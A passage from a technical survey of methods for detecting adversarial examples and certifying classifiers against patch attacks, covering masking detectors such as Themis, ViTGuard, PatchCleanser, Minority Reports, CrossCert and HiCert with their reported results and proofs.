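On IMDb film reviews, the detector caught 95.2% of examples from PWWS, an attack that greedily substitutes synonyms, at a false positive rate of 10.5%. A lower threshold raised the detection rate to 98.4% and the false positive rate to 17.7%. Without retraining, the detector also caught 95% to 97% of examples from three other attacks on the same classifier and dataset. All four attacks replace words, so this transfer is easier than the one from Carlini–Wagner to FGSM.

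The detector did worse on short texts. When trained on IMDb and tested on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which are much briefer, it caught 85% of PWWS examples, but its published scores imply a false positive rate of roughly 36%. Mosca and colleagues explain that the prediction for a short, unaltered review may depend on a single word, just as it does for an attacked one. Hiding that word can then change the prediction in both cases, so the change can't be used to distinguish them.

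### Choosing which words to hide

Mosca and colleagues' detector runs the classifier once per word, which is slow for long documents. Several other text detectors first guess which words are suspicious and hide only those. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes one called GradMask, which uses gradients to pick important words, masks them and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its original prediction changes. The paper's own detector, GradMLMD, adds a masked language model, which is a network trained to fill in missing words.

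*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) also hides the most important words, but measures how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves. It moved about twice as far for adversarial texts as for clean ones. Detection accuracy was above 85% across three datasets, three types of attack and two classifiers, and hiding five words gave nearly the full performance. For attacks that replace whole words, detection worked better when the altered words ranked highly by gradient. Detecting attacks that alter individual characters required a different way of choosing which words to hide.

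*RTD-Guard* (2026) needs no gradients. It uses a separate network, already trained to recognise replaced words, to estimate how out of place each word is. It then masks the $k$ most suspicious words together and flags the text if confidence in the label changes by more than a threshold. The classifier runs only twice, on the original and on the masked text. If an attacker chooses replacements that suit the context, the separate network may select the wrong words, and masking them will leave the attack in place.

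*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) provides a guarantee about finding altered features when a classifier votes over many random subsets of the input. If an attacker may change at most $T$ features, the method computes the minimum number of changed features that must appear among the $e$ features with the highest attributions. The proof uses the fact that a changed feature can affect only the votes of subsets that contain it. To change the classifier's result, the attacker has to change many of those votes, which gives the changed features high attributions. The guarantee applies to inputs whose label the attack has changed, so a defender still needs another way to identify those inputs.

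## Erasing random pixels and filling them in again

Erase-and-restore deletes about a tenth of an image's pixels at random and fills each gap from the surrounding pixels before running the classifier again. Zuo and Zeng built a detector called Themis on this idea. Themis needs 12 classifier runs per image, compared with 3,073 for leave-one-out on a CIFAR-10 image, because it tests only whether the classifier's output changes when a random sample of pixels is replaced, rather than measuring each pixel's effect separately.

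### How Themis works

The filling step uses inpainting, a family of techniques for repairing damaged parts of a picture from the undamaged parts. Zuo and Zeng chose an algorithm that Alexandru Telea published in 2004. It starts at the edge of each gap and works inwards, estimating each missing pixel from a weighted average of known pixels nearby. Themis handles an image as follows:

1. Erase 10% of the pixels, chosen at random.
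2. Fill the gaps by inpainting.
3. Repeat with new random pixels until there are 11 restored copies.
4. Run the classifier on the original image and on all 11 copies, and join the 12 outputs into one list.
5. Pass the list to a second, much smaller classifier, which labels the image clean or adversarial.

On CIFAR-10 the list has 120 numbers, ten for each output. On ImageNet it would have 12,000, so Zuo and Zeng shorten each output to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which describes data by the few directions in which they vary most. They seem to apply it separately to each image's 12 outputs, since they chose 11 copies partly to have more outputs than components. The standard version of this analysis first subtracts the average output. If they used it, the ImageNet detector works only from the differences among the 12 outputs. On CIFAR-10 the list includes the original image's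 full output, so the detector can detect low confidence from that output alone.

For the second classifier, Zuo and Zeng tried a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that best separates two groups, and AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules. Both need adversarial examples for training, as ML-LOO does.

### Why the gaps need filling

Zuo and Zeng tested the restoring step on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that a 32-layer ResNet labelled correctly. Erasing 5% of the pixels without restoring them cut accuracy to 36%, and erasing 15% cut it to 24.2%, so a changed label would be weak evidence that an image was adversarial. With inpainting, accuracy stayed between 90.5% and 96.6%.

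They then made three Carlini–Wagner versions of each image, with the confidence setting $\kappa$ at 0, 0.4 and 1. After erasing and restoring 5% to 15% of the pixels, only 3.1% to 7.1% of the attacks still worked. The success rate was lowest at 10%, which is one reason they chose that amount. On ImageNet, erasing and restoring 5% of the pixels left 96.3% of clean images correctly labelled and about 4.1% of attacks working.

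A compact mask does less damage to clean images than erasing random pixels. Li and colleagues hide 49 pixels with a 7-by-7 square, about as many as randomly erasing 5% of the image would remove, and don't fill them in. Their results at the default threshold still imply that more than 80% of clean images kept an average entropy below 0.1 bits.

The arrangement of the erased pixels is a likely cause of the difference, although the two experiments also used different networks. The early layers of a typical CIFAR-10 network process the image in windows of 3 by 3 pixels. Erasing a random 5% of the pixels puts at least one erased pixel in 37% of those windows, and erasing 10% affects 61%. Erasing a 7-by-7 square affects only about 8%.

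Scattered gaps are also easier to fill than solid blocks. When a detector erases 10% of the pixels at random, an erased pixel has about seven of its eight neighbours left on average. The centre of an erased 7-by-7 square is four pixels from the nearest surviving pixel, so inpainting it takes much more guesswork.

The quality of the filling affects detection too. Zuo and Zeng replaced inpainting with a median filter, which gives a damaged pixel the middle value of the 3-by-3 window around it. On CIFAR-10 with the 32-layer ResNet, the AUC fell from 99.5% to 91.6% with the SVM and from 99.9% to 93.7% with AdaBoost.

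Filling also helps with text. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* compares its detector with and without the language model that fills in hidden words, and finds that this model is critical for separating adversarial texts from normal ones. The paper suggests that filling works better when the detector hides one word at a time, because hiding several at once leaves too little normal text to work from.

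### How much of an attack a 10% repair can undo

The two-class linear classifier from earlier shows why replacing a tenth of the pixels can be enough. Suppose the true class leads by $m$ on the clean image, and the attack stops when the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. The perturbation has then moved the margin by $m + \kappa$. If inpainting recovers the original content of a share $q$ of the pixels, and the perturbation is evenly spread, the true class regains the lead when

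$$q > \frac{\kappa}{m+\kappa}.$$

At $\kappa = 0$, any repair is enough. At $\kappa = 1$, restoring 10% of the pixels is enough if the true class originally led by more than 9. At $\kappa = 50$, with the same original lead, the defender would have to restore about 85% of the pixels.

Real inpainting is imperfect and real networks aren't linear, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that Themis should work best on attacks that stop soon after the label changes, the only kind Zuo and Zeng used when testing it on its own.

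### What Themis caught

For each network, Zuo and Zeng collected 30,000 clean images, 15,000 Carlini–Wagner examples and 15,000 DeepFool examples. They trained Themis on 80% of each set and tested it on the rest.

| Dataset and network | Second classifier | False positive rate | Carlini–Wagner caught | DeepFool caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | SVM | 0.6% | 100% | 99.4% |
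| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | AdaBoost | 0.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet | SVM | 2.8% | 99.4–99.6% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet | AdaBoost | 0.9% | 99.2–99.4% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SVM | 3.5% | 97.9–98.7% | 93.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AdaBoost | 2.7% | 98.9–99.3% | 95.0% |

These false positive rates come from about 6,000 clean images each, so they are far more precise than SWM-AED's, which come from 100. But if one in 1,000 inputs were an attack, only about 14% of warnings would be real at a false positive rate of 0.6%, and about 3.5% at a rate of 2.7%.

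The attacks were easy in that they didn't make the classifier very confident in the wrong class. When the wrong class leads by 1, the classifier's confidence is at most 73%, and at $\kappa = 0$ the top two classes are nearly tied. As with SWM-AED, the original output alone might have revealed many of these attacks, but Zuo and Zeng didn't test this.

They measured how much erasing and restoring pixels changes the model's output, using 1,000 pairs of clean and adversarial ImageNet images. For each image, they averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the original image and its restored version over ten repeats. With the threshold that worked best on these images, this average alone detected 96.1% of Carlini–Wagner examples with no false positives, and 89.3% of DeepFool examples at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

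This result is better evidence for the method than the main table, because the divergence is zero if the classifier is equally unsure before and after the repair. It also shows that most of the detection doesn't depend on the second classifier. But a small margin makes the output easier to move, so the result doesn't rule out a test that measures the margin directly and takes less compute.

The number of repeats hardly mattered on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, AdaBoost's false positive rate fell from 6.6% to 1.4% and its detection rate rose from 91–94% to 98–99% between the fewest and the most repeats Zuo and Zeng tried. They attributed this to the extra principal components that more copies provide, and found little further gain beyond 11 copies.

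Zuo and Zeng also conclude that a detector trained on one network works on another. When they trained Themis on one of the CIFAR-10 networks and tested it on the other, it caught 97.9% to 100% of Carlini–Wagner examples. A detector trained on Carlini–Wagner examples caught 96% to 97% of DeepFool examples. But they give no false positive rates for these tests, and a detector could reach the same detection rates while flagging far more clean images on the new network.

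Themis added about 1.01 seconds to the 1.08 seconds that ResNet-50 took to classify an ImageNet picture on a GeForce GTX 1070. The graphics processor ran the copies of the picture in parallel, so they took about as long as one image. Inpainting took 0.26 seconds and comparing the outputs with principal component analysis took 0.74, so a simpler comparison would remove most of the delay.

Zuo and Zeng designed Themis only for attacks that change an image by a small Euclidean distance, and they excluded patch attacks. The table has no results for PGD, BIM or FGSM. To cover attacks that change few pixels, they combined Themis with an earlier detector of theirs that inpaints conspicuous pixels instead of random ones, and flagged an image if either detector did. With AdaBoost, the combined detector caught 99.6% of JSMA examples and 96.4% of Carlini–Wagner examples at a false positive rate of 1.5%.

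### ME-Net: rebuilding the image to classify it

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image, but it uses the result to classify the image, not to detect adversarial examples. The method relies on the rows and columns of a photograph not being independent.

Matrix completion (the paper uses the broader term matrix estimation) fills in a table of numbers by assuming that a few patterns explain most of it. If every row of a table is a multiple of the first, and the first two rows are 2, 4, 6 and 3, ?, 9, the missing number must be 6. Such a table has rank 1, and a table that needs $r$ patterns has rank $r$. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 rows, but for 90% of the images, fewer than five patterns capture at least 90% of the image's energy (the sum of its squared values).

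If $X$ is the damaged image and $\Omega$ the set of surviving pixels, ME-Net's main version looks for the image $\hat M$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat M} \|\hat M\|_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat M_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \ \text{ for } (i,j) \in \Omega.$$

The nuclear norm $\|\hat M\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its patterns. Keeping the sum small favours images with few patterns. The rebuilt image only has to match the surviving pixels approximately, so rebuilding can also weaken the perturbation in those pixels. Telea's inpainting leaves them unchanged.

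Yang, Zhang and colleagues made ten copies of each training image, removed a different share of pixels from each copy, rebuilt the copies and trained the classifier on the results. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, the shares ranged from 0% to 20%. At test time, ME-Net applies one random mask that removes the average share of pixels, rebuilds the image and classifies it. This training adapts the network to rebuilt images, but the defender has to replace the original classifier.

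ME-Net labelled 94.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly more than the 93.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18. The researchers attacked a separately trained copy of the network and tested the original on the resulting images. Against 40-step PGD, ME-Net's accuracy was 91.3% and the ordinary network's was 0%. Against the Boundary Attack, which needs no such copy, the figures were 87.4% and 3.5%. ME-Net's accuracy was much lower when the attack took the rebuilding into account.

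The PGD result suggests that rebuilding the image can work against more than the low-margin attacks Zuo and Zeng tested. But ME-Net changes the classifier as well as the image, so its accuracy doesn't show how well the same rebuilding would work in a detector with a fixed classifier.

### Rebuilding hidden patches with a masked autoencoder

Newer detectors fill the gaps with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to predict the hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Training it requires only unlabeled clean images. Because it has learned what objects look like, it can fill much larger gaps than Telea's algorithm, and detectors typically hide half or more of the patches.

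The simplest score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the hidden patches and the network's predictions. Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, expected this error to be larger on adversarial images, since the autoencoder was trained only on clean ones. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to decide whether the errors differed from those on clean images.

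On ImageNet, at a false positive rate of 20%, the detector caught an average of about 82% of adversarial examples over eight attacks. It caught 97% of FGSM and 91% of PGD examples with a limit of 8/255, but only 57% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 59% from a version of PGD that limits the Euclidean distance. The small-margin explanation predicts nearly the reverse pattern for masking detectors. The results differ because the reconstruction error depends on how unnatural the pixels look and doesn't involve the classifier, so a faint perturbation can go undetected however close the image is to a decision boundary.

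Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, offer an explanation for the larger error. A masked autoencoder uses attention, a set of weights that determine how much each visible patch contributes to each prediction. On clean images, most of the weight goes to similar patches, while on attacked images it can shift to distant, unrelated ones. They derive a lower bound on the error, which in simplified form is

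$$L_{\text{adv}} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{clean}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a\,\Delta^2 - c\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the attention weights and $a$ and $c$ stand for the remaining terms. The bound contains only half of the clean error and subtracts $c$, so it guarantees a larger error only when the attention changes a lot. In their experiments, attention shifted sharply even with a perturbation limit of 0.01, and the error rose with it.

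Dou and colleagues use the error to clean images instead of flagging them. They adjust the pixels in small steps that lower the error, much like PGD in reverse. Their best version, which also fine-tunes the rebuilding network, correctly labelled 93.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 62.1% of images under a PGD attack on the cleaner and classifier together. The purifier in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) also uses masking, but its network is trained to remove perturbations directly.

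*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) combines detection and cleaning for hospitals that train a shared classifier without sharing patients' scans. A masked autoencoder picks out the scans with the largest reconstruction errors, and a second network cleans only those. On brain scans under a PGD attack, the system's accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 49.5% for an adversarially trained baseline. On unattacked scans, its accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.3% for the baseline.

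Karami and colleagues don't report how often the detector catches adversarial images, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the detector. The detector also flags a preset share of images, 18% for the brain scans and 5% for CIFAR-10. If it ranks the images against one another, it will flag that share whether or not anyone has attacked them.

### Comparing the classifier's response

Like Themis, *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) compares the classifier's response to the original image with its response to the repaired one. It protects vision transformers that add an extra token to the image patches to collect information for the final label. The detector hides a random half of the patches, rebuilds them with a masked autoencoder and runs the classifier on both versions of the image. It then measures the Euclidean distance between the two versions for the extra token's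 attention to each patch, and separately for the token's internal values. The combined detector flags the image if either distance is above its threshold.

An experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, kept the autoencoder fixed and changed only the score. The figures are AUCs. Patch-Fool is an attack that can change four of the image's 196 patches by any amount.

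| What the detector compares | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Patch-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (reconstruction error) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Class probabilities, from logits divided by 10 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Internal values of the extra token | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Reconstruction error again detected the Carlini–Wagner attack poorly, while even the class probabilities detected it well. The autoencoder apparently removed enough of the perturbation to change the classifier's response, but the change in the pixels was too small to stand out.

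The combined detector gave these detection rates on a transformer with 16-pixel patches. The researchers made the SGM examples by attacking a ResNet-18, then tried them on the transformer.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1% false positives | CIFAR-10, 5% | Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | Tiny-ImageNet, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 95.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 83.0% | 98.0% | 86.7% | 96.4% |
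| Patch-Fool | 99.7% | 100% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| SGM | 87.0% | 98.8% | 43.2% | 86.8% |

Sun and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 50 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, far above Zuo and Zeng's maximum of 1, and counted only attacks that had changed a correct label. Their results are good across the widest range of tests for any detector that fills in what it hides. The main weakness was against SGM on Tiny-ImageNet, where the detection rate at 5% false positives fell to 46.2% on a transformer with 32-pixel patches. The Tiny-ImageNet attacks had a perturbation limit of 0.06, about twice the usual 8/255, which may have made some of them easier to detect.

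Training the autoencoder requires no adversarial examples, but Sun and colleagues chose which transformer layer to compare by testing each one on FGSM examples. They also ran the autoencoder twice, only for patch attacks, so that it rebuilt every patch. A single random mask over half the image has only about a 6% chance of hiding all four of Patch-Fool's patches. A defender who doesn't know the attack type would have to rebuild the whole image every time. In a test on CIFAR-100, rebuilding the whole image slightly improved detection of the other attacks too.

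Masking a random half of the image worked better than masking only the main object or only the background. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the AUC of the attention score was 0.94 with random masks, 0.88 with background masks and 0.75 with object masks. When the object is masked, the autoencoder has to fill it in from the background alone, which changes the classifier's response to clean images as well.

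Rebuilding half an image took 2.4 milliseconds, and one run of the classifier took 0.2. Screening requires both the rebuild and a second classifier run, so it takes about 13 times as long as classification alone. The attention score also depends on the transformer's design. On CaiT, a variant that adds the extra token only in its last layers, the attention score's AUC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 on four attacks, while the score based on the token's internal values stayed at 0.90 or above.

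## Masks that cover every possible patch position

A single random mask, like ViTGuard's, will often miss part of a patch attack. If the attacker is limited to a single patch of limited size, the defender can instead use a covering mask set, which is a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The defender can then prove that no patch up to that size will cause an undetected error on a particular clean image, whatever the patch contains.

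### Why a wrong label must disagree with a masked copy

The simplest version of the detector runs the classifier on the unmasked image and on every masked copy. It warns if any copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. Let $C$ be the classifier, $x$ a clean image with true label $y$, and $x_M$ the copy of $x$ under mask $M$. The proof needs one condition:

$$C(x_M) = y \quad \text{for every mask } M \text{ in the covering set.}$$

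The rest follows in a few steps:

1. The attacker turns $x$ into $x'$ by changing pixels only inside the patch.
2. Some mask $M^*$ in the set hides the whole patch.
3. The copies $x'_{M^*}$ and $x_{M^*}$ are identical, because the two images differ only in pixels that $M^*$ hides.
4. The classifier therefore gives $x'_{M^*}$ the label $y$.
5. If $C(x')$ is wrong, it differs from the label of this copy, and the detector warns.

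One disagreement is enough to detect an attack, even if the attacker controls the labels of all the other copies. SWM-AED averages over its masked copies, so it can miss a disagreement in a single copy. The filling under the mask can be anything that doesn't depend on the hidden pixels, such as a black or grey square or inpainting from pixels outside the mask.

The certificate applies to a clean image whose true label the tester knows. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and that meet the condition. It isn't a detection rate, because an attack on an image without a certificate may still fail or trigger a warning.

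A clean image that the classifier labels correctly gets a certificate exactly when it triggers no warning, so every false alarm on such an image also means a missing certificate. To certify more of these images without changing the rule, a defender needs a classifier whose answers change less under the masks.

### How to build a covering set

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give a method for building the set. Suppose the image is $n$ pixels wide, the largest patch is $p$ pixels wide, and the defender can afford $k$ mask positions along each side. The stride $s$ and the side of the mask $m$ are

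$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions per side, the stride is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back so that it ends at the edge of the image. Using the same positions for the rows gives 36 masks, each of which hides 8% of the image.

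A 32-pixel patch can start at any column from 0 to 192. The mask at column 0 reaches column 63, so it hides every patch that starts at columns 0 to 32. A patch that starts at column 33 would stick out by one pixel, so the next mask starts there. Each mask covers 33 starting columns, and the six masks cover all 193.

If the defender uses fewer masks, each must be larger. With two positions per side, four masks are enough, but each is 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image. Fewer clean images will keep their labels under masks this large, so fewer will meet the condition.

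### What the proof assumes

The defender has to know the maximum size of the patch. A patch one pixel wider than expected can break the proof. With the 36 masks above, a 33-pixel patch that starts at column 32 sticks out of the first mask on one side and the second mask on the other. This happens at four starting columns and four starting rows, which account for about 4% of the patch's possible positions. At those positions, the attacker controls only a thin strip of visible pixels in the best-masked copy, so the attack may well fail, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

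The standard proof also assumes one patch. To allow for two, the defender has to hide every pair of mask positions. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations of one or two masks, and 66,711 combinations of one to four. Covering an attack on scattered pixels, such as Pixle, could require so many masks at once that little of the image would remain. OnePixel in its basic form is easier to cover, because a single altered pixel is a very small patch.

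The proof doesn't apply to perturbations spread over the whole image. A 64-pixel mask removes only 8% of such a perturbation, so no masked copy of the attacked image matches the clean image under the same mask. The model can then assign every copy the same wrong label. In the linear example used earlier, the evenly spread perturbation of 12 leaves the wrong class far ahead wherever the mask is, so the agreement rule would not detect the attack.

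### Minority Reports: votes in a grid of predictions

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses masks slightly larger than the patch, so that several neighbouring masks each hide it completely. Against a 5-by-5-pixel patch, it slides a 7-by-7-pixel grey square over the image one pixel at a time. On CIFAR-10 this gives a 26-by-26 grid of predictions. Wherever the patch is, the masks that cover it produce a 3-by-3 block of predictions that the attacker can't influence.

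In the simplest version of the detector, each 3-by-3 block votes for a class if its nine predictions agree, and otherwise casts no vote. The detector flags the image if the votes include more than one class. Suppose a sticker makes the classifier mistake a cat for a truck. Most blocks vote "truck", but the block where the mask hides the sticker still votes "cat", so the detector flags the image. If the attacker avoids creating any votes for "truck", all the votes are for "cat", the correct class.

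The full version replaces unanimity with a confidence threshold. A block votes for a class if its average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches the threshold. An image gets a certificate only if every block votes for the correct class, because an attacker could place the patch where a block abstains and then change the other votes. Lowering the threshold reduces abstentions and certifies more images, but it also causes more false alarms by giving more weight to ordinary errors.

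The table shows three settings. Clean accuracy here counts only images that the system labels correctly without a warning.

| Threshold | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | MNIST clean | MNIST certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 92.4% | 43.8% | 99.4% | 64.2% |
| Medium | 90.6% | 62.1% | 99.0% | 75.8% |
| Low | 78.8% | 77.6% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

The CIFAR-10 network labels 92.5% of images correctly without any masks, so the low threshold lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points, probably mostly through false alarms. But nearly all the images that still pass have a certificate.

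### PatchGuard++: masking features instead of pixels

Minority Reports needs 676 classifier runs for a CIFAR-10 image and far more for a large photograph. For high-resolution images, McCoyd and colleagues suggest a larger stride, which requires a larger mask. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) instead applies the mask inside the network.

Xiang and Mittal's network computes each feature from a region of 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a limited number of features. If the region is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring regions are $t$ pixels apart, a mask over the feature map has to be $\lceil (p+r-1)/t \rceil$ features wide to hide everything that a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect. The network extracts the features once and repeats only the final part of the calculation for each mask, which takes little computation. Xiang and Mittal estimate that Minority Reports needs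 100 times as much computation as their method.

The detector warns if a masked prediction differs from the original one and has a confidence above a threshold. An image is certified only if every masked prediction is correct and has a confidence above the same threshold. On ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image, a threshold of 0.5 gave 60.9% clean accuracy and 39.0% certified accuracy. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased clean accuracy to 62.9% but reduced certified accuracy to 28.0%.

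The low clean accuracy comes mainly from the network, which processes only small regions at a time and so can't use an object's overall shape. By contrast, the vision transformer that Xiang and colleagues later used labels 84.8% of ImageNet images correctly without a defence.

### PatchCleanser: recovering the label

A warning doesn't provide the correct label. An attacker can also stop the system from working by using a patch that keeps changing the label and so keeps triggering warnings. A driverless car may have nobody to take over after a warning. Certified recovery is a stronger guarantee than certified detection because the system returns the correct label for every allowed patch.

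One round of masks isn't enough for this. If 35 copies are labelled "cat" and one is labelled "dog", the dog may be the truth behind the patch or an ordinary error caused by a mask. PatchCleanser uses a second round to decide:

1. Run the classifier on every singly masked copy. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one, and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask.
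3. If all the doubly masked versions of a copy keep that copy's label, return it.
4. If no copy passes, return the most common label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, which ensures that PatchCleanser can't return a wrong label. The singly masked copies can't all have the same wrong label, because one of them hides the patch and is labeled correctly. A copy with a wrong label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the most common label is wrong, the copy that hides the patch has a different label. All its doubly masked versions keep that label, so PatchCleanser returns the correct label before reaching step 4.

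With a vision transformer and 36 masks, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of about 84% on ImageNet at the three main patch sizes, less than a percentage point below the undefended network. Its certified accuracy was 66.4% for a patch covering 1% of the image, 62.1% for 2% and 59.0% for 3%. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 pixels, with a patch covering 2.4%, clean accuracy was 98.7% and certified accuracy was 89.1%.

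Using more masks certifies more images but takes longer. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet images, using 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image and certified 62.2% of the images. The fastest setting took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3%. Clean accuracy hardly differed, at 83.8% and 82.7%.

Xiang and colleagues also relaxed the assumptions about the patch. They showed that six rectangular shapes are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from long thin strips to squares. On 500 ImageNet images, allowing all these rectangles lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. With two square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. Certified accuracy also fell as patches got larger, to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch.

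With the same network and masks, the detection method from Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% against a 2% patch, compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, but only at a lower clean accuracy. When the detector's clean accuracy was close to 84%, its certified accuracy was about 60%, so at that level PatchCleanser recovered labels with almost no loss in certified accuracy.

### CrossCert: the right label without a warning

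PatchCleanser gives no warning when its label may be wrong. Adding the simple agreement rule doesn't fully solve this, because the rule warns whenever masked copies disagree, even if PatchCleanser recovers the correct label. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares PatchCleanser's label with that of a different recovery method to avoid some of these unnecessary warnings.

The other method classifies small pieces of the image separately and takes a vote among their labels. A patch can touch only a limited number of pieces. If all five pieces are labeled "panda" and a patch can change two of those labels, "panda" still wins three to two. CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label and warns if the two methods disagree or if PatchCleanser falls back on the most common label. If both methods have a recovery certificate for the same label, no allowed patch can change the label or trigger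 a warning.

The three guarantees had different certified accuracies on ImageNet with a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image. Clean accuracy was 81.8%.

| Guarantee for every allowed patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| The system gives the right label or a warning | 63.2% |
| The system gives the right label, perhaps with a warning | 57.8% |
| The system gives the right label without a warning | 39.5% |

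The last guarantee matters most for a system with no fallback. It's also the hardest to get, because an image needs certificates from both methods, and the voting method has to recognise objects from small pieces.

### Images whose masked copies disagree

The agreement rule gives no certificate to an image if even one mask changes its label. An attacker can place the patch under that mask and try to make every copy agree on the same wrong label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch and found that a real attack succeeded on almost all images without a certificate. Few of these images were therefore safe in practice for this rule and dataset, although McCoyd and colleagues had suspected that many images without a certificate would be.

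Zhou and colleagues' HiCert also uses the confidence of the masked copies. It keeps the agreement rule and adds a warning if any copy has the same label as the unmasked image but confidence below a threshold $\tau$. It certifies a clean image if every masked copy with a wrong label has confidence below $\tau$.

This works even if the attacker places the patch where it will be covered by a mask whose copy already had a wrong label. The mask removes the patch, so that copy keeps its label and its low confidence. If its label differs from the new label of the unmasked image, the agreement rule triggers a warning. If the labels match, the low confidence triggers the added rule. If the patch is instead under a mask whose copy had the right label, the original proof applies.

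HiCert certified many more images but also gave many more false alarms. The table gives results for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, using a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The false positive rates are derived from the published breakdown and include clean images that the classifier gets wrong.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | False positive rate | Right label without a warning, clean images |
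|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 69.3% | 24% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 35% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 57% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 86% | 13.7% |

At $\tau$ = 0.8, nearly all of the 82.5% of clean images that the classifier labels correctly have a certificate, but the detector warns about more than half of all clean images. Compared with the agreement rule, this setting raises certified accuracy by 13 points and lowers the share of clean images labeled correctly without a warning by 27 points. This might be acceptable for a checkpoint that can inspect every flagged item, but probably not for a system that has to act on its own.

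HiCert's published clean accuracy is 82.5% in every row because warnings don't count as errors. Minority Reports counts a warning on a clean image as an error. By that standard, HiCert's clean accuracy at $\tau$ = 0.8 would be 42.4%, so the two papers' clean accuracies aren't comparable.

HiCert can also protect images that the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose the classifier misreads a cliff warning sign as a sign for no speed limit, but its predictions on the masked copies disagree and trigger an alert. An attacker could use the patch to remove the disagreement while keeping the wrong label. Some earlier certificates don't rule this out because they cover only changes from the classifier's original label. HiCert's certificate rules it out, and at $\tau$ = 0.8 about two thirds of the misclassified ImageNet images are certified.

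### Training a classifier to tolerate masks

All these certificates depend on how stable the classifier is when a mask hides part of a clean image. McCoyd and colleagues train their network on partly covered images and give it an extra input that marks the covered pixels. They found the defence "extremely ineffective" without this training, which hardly changed the network's accuracy on uncovered images. PatchCleanser's default training also covers two random squares, each 128 pixels wide, in every image, although its proof works with any classifier.

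High accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee this stability. Zhou and colleagues compared three networks on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. They used the agreement rule and a 16-pixel patch on images enlarged to 224 pixels.

| Network | Accuracy without a defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer pre-trained to fill in hidden patches | 97.5% | 82.2% |
| Standard vision transformer | 98.8% | 59.1% |
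| ResNet | 97.9% | 42.8% |

The network with the lowest ordinary accuracy has the highest certified accuracy. A likely reason is that it was pre-trained on images with missing parts, but the networks may differ in other ways that also matter. A small symbol or digit can determine a traffic sign's meaning, so a classifier that relies on one detail can be accurate on unmasked signs and still fail when a mask covers that detail.

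### CertMask: one round of masks

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to recover the label with a single round of masks. It arranges the masks so that $k$ of them cover each possible patch position, with $k$ = 6 in the main experiments. If the predictions on the masked copies differ and one class appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common class.

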